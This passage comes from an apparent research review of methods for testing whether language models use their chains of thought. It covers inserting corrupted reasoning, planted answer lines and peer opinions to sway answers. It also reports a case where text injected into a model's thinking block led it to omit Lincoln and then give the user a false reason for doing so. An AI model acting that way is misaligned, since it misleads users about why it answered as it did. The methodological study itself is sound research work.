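More recent work uses re-prompting to study systems in which one model acts on another's reasoning. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, had four models write reasoning chains for questions in mathematics, science and common sense, then gave the chains to seven other models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The four models also wrote corrupted versions of their own chains. Each corrupted version kept the original's length and tone but contained one fatal error and had no final answer.

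The prompt gave the chain under the heading "Logic", without attributing it to anyone, followed by the question and the words "Using the logic provided, what is the final answer?" The table shows averages over the 28 pairs of writing and reading models.

| Task | Agreement with the intact chain | Wrong answers corrected by an intact chain | Correct answers lost after a corrupted chain |
|---|---|---|---|
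| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.6% | 73.2% | 49.2% |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 96.0% | 73.4% | 40.4% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 81.9% | 64.0% | 27.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 80.5% | 74.0% | 29.9% |

The last column shows the flip rate on questions the reading model had answered correctly on its own. The corrupted chains had no preset target answer, so the study gives no adoption rate.

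How much the agreement column reveals depends on question-only accuracy. Let u be the share of questions on which the model takes its answer from a correct chain, and let q be its accuracy when it solves the question itself. The share of correct answers is then

u + (1 − u)q

Google's Gemma 2 2B solved only 40 of 833 GSM8K questions on its own, so q is about 0.05. Its 96% agreement with intact chains implies that u is about 0.96, though not exactly, because the agreement rate covers the full set of 1,319 questions. For a model with q = 0.95, the same formula gives at least 95% correct answers even if the model never uses the chain. Agreement with a correct chain is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the chain if it already knows the answer.

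The loss of correct answers is more informative, but it needs a control. On the mathematics tasks, the models disagreed with intact chains on only 3% to 4% of questions, so random variation cannot explain losses of 40% to 49%. The science and common-sense results are less certain. The models disagreed with intact chains on 18% to 20% of those questions, or about 11% to 12% without Mistral 7B, whose agreement dropped sharply. Some disagreement was justified, because some intact chains reached a wrong answer. The best control would be the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after an intact, correct chain.

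Other parts of the design also affect these rates:

- Of the 925 sampled corrupted chains on which three annotators agreed, 24.5% were incoherent. Some reading models may have been confused by the text without being persuaded by it.
- DeepSeek-R1 14B often declined to corrupt its chain and returned a correct one. Its supposedly corrupted chains overturned 15% of correct GSM8K answers, compared with 77% for those from Phi-4-reasoning.
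- Gemma 3 12B answered only 50 of 757 science questions correctly on its own, when guessing would give about 189. The much smaller Gemma 2 2B got 524 right. The experiment probably misread many of Gemma 3's answers, so its correction rate of 95% may mostly show that the chain fixed its answer format.

The exact GSM8K loss rate is also uncertain, because the paper's figures for the four writing models average 41%, while its overall figure for the same pairs is 49.2%. At either rate, corrupted chains changed many answers. Loss rates were similar on newly written questions, so the models were not just recalling memorised benchmark answers.

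Larger models were not reliably more robust. Llama 3.1 70B lost more correct answers than Phi-4 14B on all four tasks, including 36% against 27% on GSM8K. But none of the reading models was a reasoning model, and one that checks each step in its own long chain of reasoning might reject more errors.

*CoT-X* (2025) tested transfer as a way to let a small model answer with less computation by using reasoning from a larger one. It paired eight DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models in all 64 combinations on 7,501 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. Transfer was most reliable within a model family, but it also worked between families after a program had selected and rewritten the important parts of the reasoning. Text in a familiar style may therefore be easier for a model to use.

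Selecting important passages improved accuracy by up to 40.5% over truncating the chain to the same length. With a budget of 64 tokens, however, selection kept only the conclusion and the key evidence, while truncation kept the beginning of the chain and probably often lost the conclusion. The improvement shows which text was useful to the answering model, but not whether that model followed the original steps.

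### Obedience and deference

If a model answers 11:15 after reading the altered train chain, it may have accepted the false conversion, or it may have done what it thought the prompt asked. Aggarwal and colleagues instruct the model to use the supplied logic, so it could give a wrong answer by following that instruction. Even without such an instruction, a model may read the supplied text as a request, as the model did with the Lincoln hint in Hao and colleagues' case study.

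An experimenter can measure how much the model is obeying the request by changing only the request. The experimenter could ask the model to use the reasoning in one version, and in another tell it that the reasoning may contain errors and ask for the correct option. If the model adopts the reasoning far less often in the second version, much of the original effect came from the instruction.

A model may also treat the text as somebody's opinion and defer to it. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured this deference using inserted answers that gave no reasoning, such as "I go with (B)". Four open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then saw such answers from six simulated peers and answered again. In the mixed condition, three peers chose the correct answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one.

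| Model | Correct answers lost, mixed peers | Correct answers lost, all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected, mixed peers | Wrong answers corrected, all peers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

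When six peers unanimously gave a wrong answer letter without explanation, Qwen2.5-7B changed nearly all of its correct answers. An inserted chain that states its conclusion could have the same effect, even if the model doesn't use the steps. A single chain probably has less influence than six unanimous peers, so these rates do not predict how often models will adopt its conclusion.

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, because wrong peers added 47.3 points to the loss rate and correct peers added only 18.8 to the correction rate. The comparison is not quite even, because the mixed group already favoured the correct answer by three votes to one over each wrong option. Making all the peers correct was therefore a smaller change than making them all wrong. The models' wrong answers also tended to be on harder questions, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge.

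Attribution had a smaller effect than agreement. Giving one of the mixed peers a title such as "team leader" raised the loss of correct answers from 15.6% to 20.6%. A user's opinion can have a larger effect. When the user in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment suggested a wrong answer but asked what the model thought, accuracy fell by 21.3 points with an ordinary chain of thought. It fell by only 9.2 points with factored decomposition, perhaps because the model answered the subquestions without seeing the suggestion.

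To separate deference from the effect of the argument, the experimenter can add an arm with the same attribution and conclusion but no reasoning, such as "I think the train arrives at 11:15." The contribution of the steps is then

A(full chain) − A(conclusion only)

where A is the adoption rate. If the two rates are equal, the steps added nothing measurable. A partial chain without a conclusion is a useful second check, since the model has no stated answer to defer to.

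Asking a model again can also change its answer. When all six peers said they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3% of their answers, and Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B changed about 44%. The temperature was 0, so sampling noise is an unlikely cause. The peers' doubt may have contributed, but a second request could also suggest to the model that its first answer was wrong. Asking in a new conversation removes that cue but not the effect of a different prompt format.

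### Distrust and fresh solutions

The adoption rate rises when the model defers to the reasoning it is shown and falls when it distrusts that reasoning. A prompt that shows worked reasoning and then asks for the right answer resembles a grading exercise, so the model may look for a planted error and reject a false step that it would have built on in its own reasoning.

There is little direct evidence of such suspicion. Gemma-2-9B seldom followed its peers even when they were all correct, so it was not simply recognising their mistakes. But its own earlier answer was still in the conversation, and it may have favoured that answer rather than distrusted the peers. In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment, agreement with intact mathematical chains was high, which makes general distrust unlikely. Models are also poor at detecting edits to their own chains, even after a warning.

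The unedited chain helps to show whether the model tends to check or reject any reasoning it is given. If it checks or rejects the unedited chain as often as the altered one, its reaction has little to do with the mistake. If it rejects only the altered chain, it probably found the error.

A model can also silently bypass the supplied reasoning and solve the question itself. The adoption rate would then be zero, even though the model could have used the reasoning if it had needed to. Question-only accuracy, measured in the same answer format, shows how often the model can solve the question without the reasoning.

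More reasoning does not reliably protect models from misleading text. Qu and colleagues found that asking models to think step by step reduced the loss of correct answers only when all the peers were wrong. Separately asking the models to reflect on an answer made them less likely to change it, whether it was right or wrong.

The experimenter can read an open model's new chain and see whether it quotes the inserted text, corrects it or starts again. A summary of a closed model's reasoning may not show this.

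### Whether models recognise their own messages

Moving a chain of reasoning into the user's message might matter less if models recognised their own reasoning wherever it appeared. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested whether the label on a message affects how models treat it. They placed each of 150 texts in an assistant, a user and a system message, using the chat template of each of 25 open models. The model had not necessarily generated the text in the assistant message.

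In 13 models, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. Seven of the 13 also identified the message as their own when asked who wrote it. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for the assistant version and at most 0.07 for the other two versions. The other 12 models showed neither effect.

Li and colleagues then edited a small part of the activations, eight directions in each layer. Giving an assistant message the values of a user message reduced the rate of "you" to 0.07 or less in all seven setups. The opposite edit made the models more likely to claim a user's message as their own, but how much more likely varied widely. Recognition therefore depends on an internal mark that comes from the message's role, not on who wrote the words.

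The mark also affected behaviour when nobody asked about authorship. In a guessing game, one message announced that its writer would choose the secret number. The model had to choose the number if the message was its own and guess it if the message came from the user. Editing the mark changed which part the models played. It did not affect simple reading, as they still identified the last number in a message at least 93% of the time, whatever the message's role.

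A model therefore probably stops treating its own chain of thought as its own once an experimenter pastes it into the user's message. Adding "You wrote this earlier" might partly reverse this, but Li and colleagues varied only the role label, so their results do not show whether telling the model it wrote the text has the same effect as changing the label.

The size of the placement effect may also depend on the model. In models that recognised their own messages, moving a text from the assistant to the user changed next-token predictions about five times as much as moving it between the user and the system. In models with neither the mark nor the recognition, it changed them only about half as much. These are changes in predicted wording, so they do not show how often a false step would change a final answer.

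The conversation's layout also affected recognition. Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised an assistant message when it answered a user's request, but not when it opened the conversation. A re-prompting study should therefore use the same message order in every arm.

### What re-prompting measures

Re-prompting measures how persuasive or usable a text is when the model reads it as evidence. Persuasiveness is clearest when a false chain of reasoning accompanies a question the model can answer on its own, because the model has to give up a correct answer to adopt the target answer. The clearest test of usability is a correct chain on a question the model can't answer without help.

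Neither result shows directly that the model's answer depended on its own chain. A model could accept a user's claim that 85 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, yet work out 11:05 internally when it solves the problem itself. Another model could correct that mistake in a user's message, yet depend on its own written conversion whenever it does the sum.

Re-prompting provides evidence about whether a chain is sufficient, but not about whether it was necessary. If a model cannot solve a set of problems without reasoning, but can after it receives its own earlier chain with the conclusion removed, the remaining steps must contain useful information that the model can read. If the chain does not help, it may omit something that the original computation used, or the model may be worse at using the text in its new position.

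Re-prompting tests a system's reasoning more directly when the system normally receives that reasoning in a prompt. In factored decomposition, the model reads the subanswers in the user's turn before it gives its final answer, so changing a subanswer there alters an input the system actually uses, in its usual place. The same applies when one model writes a plan and another carries it out.

To apply re-prompting results to a model that reasons and answers in a single turn, the experimenter needs evidence that it makes little difference where the reasoning text is placed. Re-prompting comes closest to single-turn reasoning when the experimenter uses the model's own chain, cuts it off before the conclusion, doesn't tell the model to trust the text, and includes an unedited control. On an open model, the experimenter can then insert the same text by prefix forcing and see whether the answers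 change in the same way.

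## When the model copies a written answer or ignores the text

A model can give the target answer without following the inserted argument. Suppose the altered train chain ends with "The answer is 11:15." The model can answer (C) by copying that line, without using the false conversion of 85 minutes. A model can also keep its original answer because the question is easy. If it answers (B), it may have worked out 11:05 directly from the question. Both problems affect prefix forcing and re-prompting, because both methods give the model the question and the inserted text.

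### The effect of an answer line

In a May 2026 preprint, Garcia tested for copying using worked solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each solution ended with a line such as "The answer is 24." Garcia divided the solutions into thirds and corrupted one third at a time by swapping operations, such as plus for minus, and raising numbers by one. The model was then asked for the answer. Garcia repeated the test, replacing the answer line with a sentence that contained no answer. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B.

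| Part corrupted | With the answer line (100 questions) | Answer line replaced (300 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

With the answer line in place, only corrupting the last third seems to affect the answer, possibly because the model copies that line. Raising the numbers in that third by one probably also turned "The answer is 24" into "The answer is 25". When the corruption was in the first or middle third, the model could copy the correct answer from the intact last line, so its high accuracy there is poor evidence that it ignored the earlier steps.

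Without the answer line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points instead of 76. Garcia calls this a 19-fold reduction, but the 95% interval for the smaller loss runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points, so the ratio could be from about 11 to 95. The direction of the result is much more certain than its size. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning showed the same pattern on competition mathematics. Corrupting the last third reduced its accuracy from 69% to 6% with the answer line and from 54% to 51% without it.

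Garcia presents the experiment as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' method, but Garcia edited finished solutions and left the rest of the text in place. In Lanham and colleagues' mistake test, the model rewrote everything after the mistake, so the original answer was no longer in the chain. Garcia's result is mainly a warning about tests that edit a finished solution without having the model rewrite what follows.

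Garcia does not state which chat turn contained the solutions. One test puts a "Context" header before both the question and the reasoning, which suggests that everything was in one prompt, as in re-prompting. The rate of copying might differ under prefix forcing. In another test, Qwen 2.5-3B received 147 correct solutions that it had written itself, with a wrong answer line added. It adopted the wrong answer 69% of the time, compared with 63% for solutions from the data set, a difference that could easily be chance. Having written the solution itself therefore did not make the model less likely to copy the wrong answer, at least in whichever turn Garcia used.

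### Correct and corrupted reasoning with correct and wrong answers

To separate the effect of the reasoning steps from that of the answer line, Garcia combined correct or corrupted steps with a correct or wrong answer line. Garcia used 300 questions per combination for Qwen 2.5-3B and 150 for Qwen3-8B.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Accuracy, 3B | Adoption of wrong answer, 3B | Accuracy, 8B | Adoption of wrong answer, 8B |
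|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | – | 100% | – |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 56% | 35% | 65% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | – | 99% | – |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 95% | 5% | 92% |

Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the reasoning, which is true on average. For the 3B model, correcting the answer line raised accuracy by 76.5 points, averaged over both kinds of reasoning. Correcting the reasoning raised it by 21.5 points, averaged over both answer lines.

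But Garcia's estimate that the reasoning adds only 1 to 5 points understates its effect. The estimate comes from solutions with a correct answer line, where accuracy was already at least 95% and could hardly rise. With a wrong answer line, correct reasoning raised accuracy from 2% to 40% for the 3B model and from 5% to 35% for the 8B model. Both models used the reasoning on some questions but copied the wrong answer on more.

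### Which models copy, and from where

Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family copied less. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer, the 7B model adopted that answer on 59% of the 100 questions, the 14B model on 6% of the same questions and the 32B model on 1%. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 adopted 30% of the wrong answers in this format.

Copying also varies between models of the same size. In a version of the test with a more forceful answer line, Qwen 2.5-14B adopted 17.5% of the wrong answers and the newer Qwen3-14B adopted 48%. The 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning adopted 98%, so training on reasoning did not prevent copying. Copying doesn't seem to come from training models to follow instructions either, since Qwen 2.5-7B adopted 90% without that training and 59% with it.

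The result for Qwen 2.5-32B is good evidence that a model can follow the steps of a supplied solution. Qwen could not answer 70 of the 100 questions without one. When it was given correct reasoning with a wrong answer line, it still answered 93% of those 70 correctly and adopted the wrong answer only once. Since it needed the solution but didn't copy the answer line, it must have used the steps.

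The position of the answer also affects copying. Qwen 2.5-7B adopted a wrong answer on 59% of questions when it appeared in the last step, but on only 2% when it appeared in a header before the question. In a larger test, the adoption rate was 39% when the answer was at the end of the solution, 1% when it was in the middle and 5% when it was at the start. A neutral sentence at the end never produced the wrong answer in 100 trials, so the model was responding to the stated answer as well as its position.

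This may help explain why Ai and colleagues found an adoption rate of at most 10% in Qwen3-8B. Their finished chains probably still contained the model's original answer, and two of their three insertion points came before the end. Garcia replaced the correct answer line, so only the wrong answer was labelled as final.

### Problems caused by replacing the answer line

Removing an answer line can cause errors unrelated to the reasoning. Garcia first replaced the line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Phi-3-mini then gave the wrong sign in 58 of 100 answers, and Qwen 2.5-7B did so in 94 of 100.

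A more neutral sentence, "The calculation above gives the result", reduced the problem, but Qwen 2.5-7B still answered only about 82 of 300 questions correctly, down from 197 with the answer line. Garcia attributes this drop to the loss of the stated answer, but two other results make that unlikely. In the header test, the same model was right on 94% of questions when the only labelled answer was a wrong one in the header. In another test without an answer line, its accuracy was 32% if the sign had to match and 99% if it did not. The model could evidently get the answer from the steps, so the neutral sentence probably still caused many sign errors. If so, the rise in accuracy that Garcia found after corrupting these solutions is weak evidence of how the model uses reasoning.

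Without an answer line, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy also varied a lot between tests, from 96% in the main comparison to 58% on another 200 questions. Three other replacement sentences, tested on 500 questions, gave accuracies of 61%, 70% and 75%. The loss of only 4 points may therefore depend on the wording and questions used.

For Phi-3-mini, replacing a *correct* answer line raised accuracy from 34% to 90%. Garcia suggests that the explicit answer had sometimes overridden the reasoning, but the two agreed, so this would not have made the model wrong. A problem with the format or with reading the model's replies is more likely.

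### How much of a chain another model needs

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, studied copying by giving models partial text from correct reasoning chains. Three stronger models wrote the chains for AIME's competition mathematics problems, MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, and ZebraLogic's grid-filling puzzles. The researchers split each chain into ten parts and gave four weaker models the first part, then the first two, and so on. They used prefix forcing, placing the text in the weaker model's own reasoning segment. The weaker model then either had to answer at once or could continue reasoning.

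With complete chains, the weaker models nearly matched the stronger ones. The average gap was 0.2 points on AIME, 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and 3.6 on ZebraLogic. On their own, the weaker models had solved 16% to 46% of the AIME problems. A complete chain usually contains its answer, so these results don't show that the weaker models followed the reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues therefore compared when a model first answered correctly with when the chain first stated the correct answer. The table shows how often the model was correct before the answer appeared, counting only runs in which the stronger model had solved the problem and the model being tested was correct at some point.

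| Task | Forced answer | Free continuation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5% | 88.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | Not reported |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1% | 77.1% |

When forced to answer at once on AIME problems, the weaker models were seldom correct until the answer was already in the text for them to copy. The test itself partly causes this, since a model that has to answer at once cannot finish a long derivation. The measured rate of correct answers before that point may also be slightly too low, because Cheng and colleagues counted any standalone appearance of the correct number as the answer. If the answer is 25 and an earlier step uses 25 for something else, this method places the answer's first appearance too early.

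On ZebraLogic, models could copy parts of the answer from the chain before it stated the full grid. When forced answers first became correct, the chain had already stated 82.8% of the grid's entries on average. When models could continue freely, their answers first became correct with an average of 37.7% of the entries stated, so they worked out more of the grid themselves.

The MMLU-Pro result depends more on what the weaker models already knew. Their accuracies differed before they received any of the chain, and their ranking stayed much the same through most of it. Lucky guesses can also make a model appear to succeed early, because it gets a new attempt at each cut. A model guessing among ten options has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of at least one correct answer in five independent attempts. Taking a majority vote over five samples, as Cheng and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't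 remove it.

The 88.1% figure for free continuation on AIME appears to include problems that the weaker model could solve without help. A follow-up analysis is more informative because it excludes these problems and any chain that had already stated the answer. In the 494 remaining cases, partial reasoning seems to have helped the model solve a problem it had failed to solve alone. The text mainly provided an approach in 235 cases and an intermediate result in 234, and the other 25 were mixed or unclear. Another language model assigned these labels, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked.

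### Questions the model can answer without the text

If an answer stays the same after the experimenter damages the reasoning, the model can reach that answer without the reasoning, but it may still have used the reasoning when it was intact. The three-dots test that Zaman and Srivastava used counts an unchanged answer as unfaithful. A model that can get 11:05 directly from the train question will therefore fail the test, even if it used the written conversion the first time.

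*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) uses a more gradual score, the fall in the probability of the original answer. If corruption reduces that probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is 0.6. It can still be near zero because the question is easy, or high because the corruption changed a stated answer.

How much a model needs its chain also depends on the type of question. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) estimates the chain's influence by replacing some of the model's internal activations (patching hidden states) and measuring the effect on its answer. In its pilot tests, the influence was close to zero for many question-answering items but reached 0.56 for some logic problems.

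Question-only accuracy depends heavily on the answer format. In Garcia's tests, Qwen 2.5-3B answered 6% of the mathematics questions correctly without a solution, but 49% when it wrote its own. The 6% is a suitable baseline when the model must answer immediately, but it would be far too low for free continuation, where the model can solve the problem itself.

Garcia recommends interpreting a corruption test only if accuracy with the chain is significantly higher than question-only accuracy. This is a sensible minimum, but it compares averages, so Qwen 2.5-32B passed even though it could answer almost a third of the questions without the chain. Reporting the adoption rate separately for questions the model can and cannot answer alone avoids this problem.

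### Controls for the train question

The copying and question-only problems call for several control arms. For the train question, a researcher could use these texts with either method:

| Arm | Inserted text | What the result can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | None | If the model rarely answers 11:05, the question alone cannot explain frequent correct answers in other arms. |
| Steps without an answer | "85 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes. One hour after 9:40 is 10:40." | If the model answers 11:15 much more often than without the text, copying a stated result cannot be the reason. |
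| Answer only | "The answer is 11:15." | If the model rarely answers 11:15, a bare stated answer is not enough to explain frequent adoption after the full chain. |

Removing the line "The answer is 11:15" is not enough for the steps-only arm, because the last step also ends in 11:15. Garcia removed only the labelled answer line. The last calculation in a worked solution usually gives the answer too, so some of those solutions probably still contained an answer the model could copy.

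Neither Garcia nor Cheng and colleagues ran an answer-only arm. In the closest test, Garcia gave the 3B model corrupted reasoning with a correct answer line, and the model was right 95% of the time. The corrupted text still contained parts of the solution, so this result does not show exactly how often the model would copy an answer given without reasoning. With re-prompting, the model may also defer to a bare answer.

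The answer-only and steps-only arms are both necessary. Suppose an experiment produces these adoption rates:

- question only: 2%
- steps without an answer: 40%
- answer only: 70%
- steps and answer: 75%

The steps alone raise adoption by 38 points over the question-only arm, but they appear to add just 5 points when we compare the last two rates. The effects overlap because, on many questions, the model would follow either the steps or the stated answer alone.

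The researcher should also corrupt the chain at every position. The train question is useful here because a mistake in each step can lead to a different option:

| Altered step | Answer that follows from it |
|---|---|
| "85 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes." | (C) 11:15 |
| "One hour after 9:40 is 10:30." | (A) 10:55 |
| "Twenty-five minutes after 10:40 is 11:25." | (D) 11:25 |

For the first two mistakes, the researcher should cut the chain right after the altered step. If the original last step remains, the model can copy 11:05 and seem unaffected by the mistake. If the researcher carries the mistake through to the end, the model can copy the wrong result instead. After a cut, an answer of (C) or (A) suggests that the model used the altered step, as long as the same cut in the correct chain rarely produces that answer. The third mistake can't show whether the model reasoned or copied, because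 the altered step states the answer.

Garcia's synthetic problems show why the test should include early positions. The solutions to these 60 problems gave the important quantities at the start and did not restate the answer at the end. Corrupting the first third reduced Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third reduced it only to 70%. The first third contained the quantities for the calculation, not the answer, so the result is better evidence that the model used those quantities to calculate the answer. Garcia instead takes it as further evidence that sensitivity depends on where the answer is written.

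## Comparing the two methods on the same text

An experimenter has to insert the same text by both methods to find out whether placement itself changes a model's answer. If a model adopts one wrong chain of reasoning 35% of the time in the assistant's turn and a different one 50% of the time in the user's message, the difference could come from the texts as easily as from the placement.

### The same error in two turns

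Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors in the model's own turn, which the model then continued, and after the question in the user's message, to which the model wrote a new reply. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the inserted text is "The answer is 3." The model ended its own turn without comment, but it corrected the same sentence when it came from the user.

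Tsui measured accuracy, meaning how often the model reached the correct answer despite the error, and summarised the gap as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models, but it was small and sometimes negative for reasoning models. The table shows two Llama models that DeepSeek trained on reasoning chains from R1. The last column gives the blind spot of a comparable Llama model without that training.

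| Model and task | Accuracy, error in user's message | Accuracy, error in model's turn | Blind spot | Blind spot without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, very simple questions | 90.6% | 46.2% | 49% | 83% |
| 8B, school mathematics | 69.2% | 59.9% | 13% | 97% |
| 8B, solutions with a model's real errors | 49.1% | 48.9% | 0.5% | 89% |
| 70B, very simple questions | 95.8% | 85.0% | 11% | 46% |
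| 70B, school mathematics | 88.9% | 91.6% | −3% | 69% |
| 70B, solutions with a model's real errors | 62.5% | 65.6% | −5% | 32% |

Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In most of the ordinary instruction datasets Tsui checked, the median example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However", while the medians in two large sets of reasoning chains are 30 and 170. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could often correct the error but did not start doing so on their own.

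Accuracy sets only an upper limit on how often a model adopted the inserted answer, because the model may have given a different wrong answer. The 8B reasoning model got 59.9% of the school problems right when the error was in its own turn, so it adopted the inserted answer at most 40.1% of the time. The limit is 30.8% when the error was in the user's message. The blind spot is a ratio, so it also does not show the size of the gap. A fall from 80% to 40% and a fall from 2% to 1% both give a blind spot of 50%.

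Moving the error from the model's own turn to a user's message also changed what the model had to write. The model could stop after "The answer is 3" in its own turn, but a user's message calls for a reply, which gives the model another chance to solve the problem. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the role from that of the position in the conversation.

The gap may also be much smaller for mistakes that models make themselves. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then moved them to the user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Many of these mistakes probably came from questions the models could not solve in either format.

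*Self-Correction Bench* suggests that models without reasoning training follow an error more often under prefix forcing. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found the opposite for wrong hints given to models that search for information before answering. Across 708 paired questions, four models adopted the hint 24.2% of the time when it was in the user's turn and 14.5% when it was in the assistant's.

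But the hints in the two turns were worded differently. On a smaller set of questions, the gap between the original hints was 7 points, and it fell to zero when the user's turn used the assistant's wording. That zero is the average of +7 points for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and −7 for Nvidia's Nemotron. The 95% interval around the average runs from −6 to 6, which implies roughly ±8 or 9 points for each model, so neither model's gap is clearly different from zero. The 14-point difference between the models is harder to attribute to chance, so placement may affect them in opposite directions.

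Neither study gives flip and adoption rates for the same full chain of wrong reasoning under both methods.

### One hint in three places

In their case study, Hao and colleagues asked a model for the five most important American presidents and inserted text written as the model's own thinking. The text said, with a lot of swearing, that the list must leave out Lincoln because he was human, and that this was "my own decision" and not the user's request. They put the text in the user's message, the system message or the thinking block.

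| Place | Source named in the model's reasoning | Reason given to the user afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | The user | The user's instruction |
| System message | "the assistant's think section" | Historical criteria |
| Thinking block | The model itself | Historical criteria |

Lincoln was missing from the list in all three cases, so the placement changed whom the model credited but not whether it followed the hint. When the text was in the user's message, the model attributed the decision to the user despite an explicit statement to the contrary, so the text's position mattered more than its stated authorship. A re-prompting study that adds "You wrote this earlier" to the user's message may have the same problem.

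This evidence consists of quoted examples, without counts, from one request to one model, the 0528 version of DeepSeek-R1. Hao and colleagues write that the pattern holds "across all model families", but they tested the other models only with text in the thinking block. The phrase "the assistant's think section" may also come from the setup, because the system message told the model that its think section was private, and the hint came directly after that.

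The hint was also an instruction, which a model can follow wherever it appears. Placement could matter more for a false step in a calculation than for this hint.

### A fair design

A fair comparison crosses placement with the type of text. For each question, the experimenter inserts three texts by both methods, which gives six arms:

- the model's own unedited chain, as the control
- the bare target answer, such as "The answer is 11:15."
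- the full wrong chain, ending in the target answer

Both methods use the same questions, baseline answers, targets, temperature, number of samples and token limit. A seventh and eighth arm, with no inserted text, measure how well the model answers in each format.

The inserted text should come after the question and options in every arm. Prefix forcing always puts it there, but a re-prompting study could put it before the question, and the position can have a large effect. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) took 300 four-option questions that Qwen3.5-27B had answered correctly in all seven screening runs and added a note naming a wrong option, either alone or with a false argument.

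| Position of the note | Errors with a bare note | Errors with a false argument |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question, in the user's message | about 14% | 67.2% |
| After the options, in the user's message | 21.7% | 40.4% |

The argument therefore added about 53 points when it came before the question and 19 points when it came after the options. An experimenter who put the reasoning before the question when re-prompting could easily mistake this effect of position for an effect of the method.

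Moving the note from the start of the user's message to the end of the system message changed its role but kept it before the question. This reduced errors by only 3.4 points for the bare note and 5.6 for the argument. The role may matter more when text moves into the assistant's turn, which this comparison did not test. Li and colleagues found that moving text there changed next-token predictions far more than moving it between user and system, at least in models that recognise their own messages.

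Small changes in wording can also have a larger effect than placement. In Ni's experiment, naming a professor or the session organiser as the source, instead of another participant, raised the error rate by about 10 points with a bare note and 25 with an argument. Replacing a hedged statement with an assertive one raised it by 16 and 27 points respectively. An introduction such as "Here is some reasoning" should therefore appear in both placements or in neither.

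The experimenter should also elicit the answer in the same way under both methods. To force an answer, the experimenter can begin the model's answer with "The answer is (" each time. The two sequences then contain the same question, inserted text and ending. They differ only in the position of the markers between the user's turn and the assistant's turn, which come before the inserted text in prefix forcing and after it in re-prompting. With a reasoning model, the experimenter also closes the thinking block under both methods, although the block is empty under re-prompting.

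When the model continues freely, it may run out of tokens more often in one condition than another. About a fifth of the replies in one of Ni's conditions hit the limit. Ni therefore calculated every comparison twice, first counting all unfinished replies against the result and then in its favour. A comparison is inconclusive if its direction differs between the two calculations.

A fourth text, with generic reasoning that does not address the problem, would help show what the argument itself contributes. A full chain differs from a bare answer in length, style and content, and text that resembles reasoning may be persuasive even when it supports nothing. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports an experiment in which a simulated peer gave a fixed wrong answer. Models adopted the answer 64.8% of the time when the peer only asserted it, 78.2% when the peer added generic text that did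 not address the problem, and 87.0% when the peer gave a false argument specific to the question. Generic text therefore accounted for about 13 of the 22 points that the specific argument seemed to add. The size of this effect varied between models.

Any such text has its own effect, so the experimenter should choose it carefully. When Ni attached everyday sentences about bakeries and tomatoes to the bare note, errors fell by 4 to 7 points. Those sentences were as long as the false argument but looked nothing like reasoning. Generic reasoning followed by the target answer is a better match for a wrong chain.

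### Checks on the wrong chains

A faulty chain can cause different problems under the two methods. A phrase such as "this is incorrect" might make a model correct itself under prefix forcing, but under re-prompting it might suggest that the user wants the work checked. The experimenter should remove unsuitable chains before running either method.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, developed filters that suit this purpose, although they used them to test whether weak models can spot errors in stronger models' reasoning. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro insert one subtle error into a correct chain and carry it through to a wrong conclusion. In the example they gave Gemini, two oranges at $3 each cost $5, so a shopping bill of $14 becomes $13. They kept a chain only if it met three conditions:

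- Its length was within 15% of the original.
- It contained no telltale phrases, such as "error", "incorrect" or "I made a mistake".
- Its final answer differed from the correct one.

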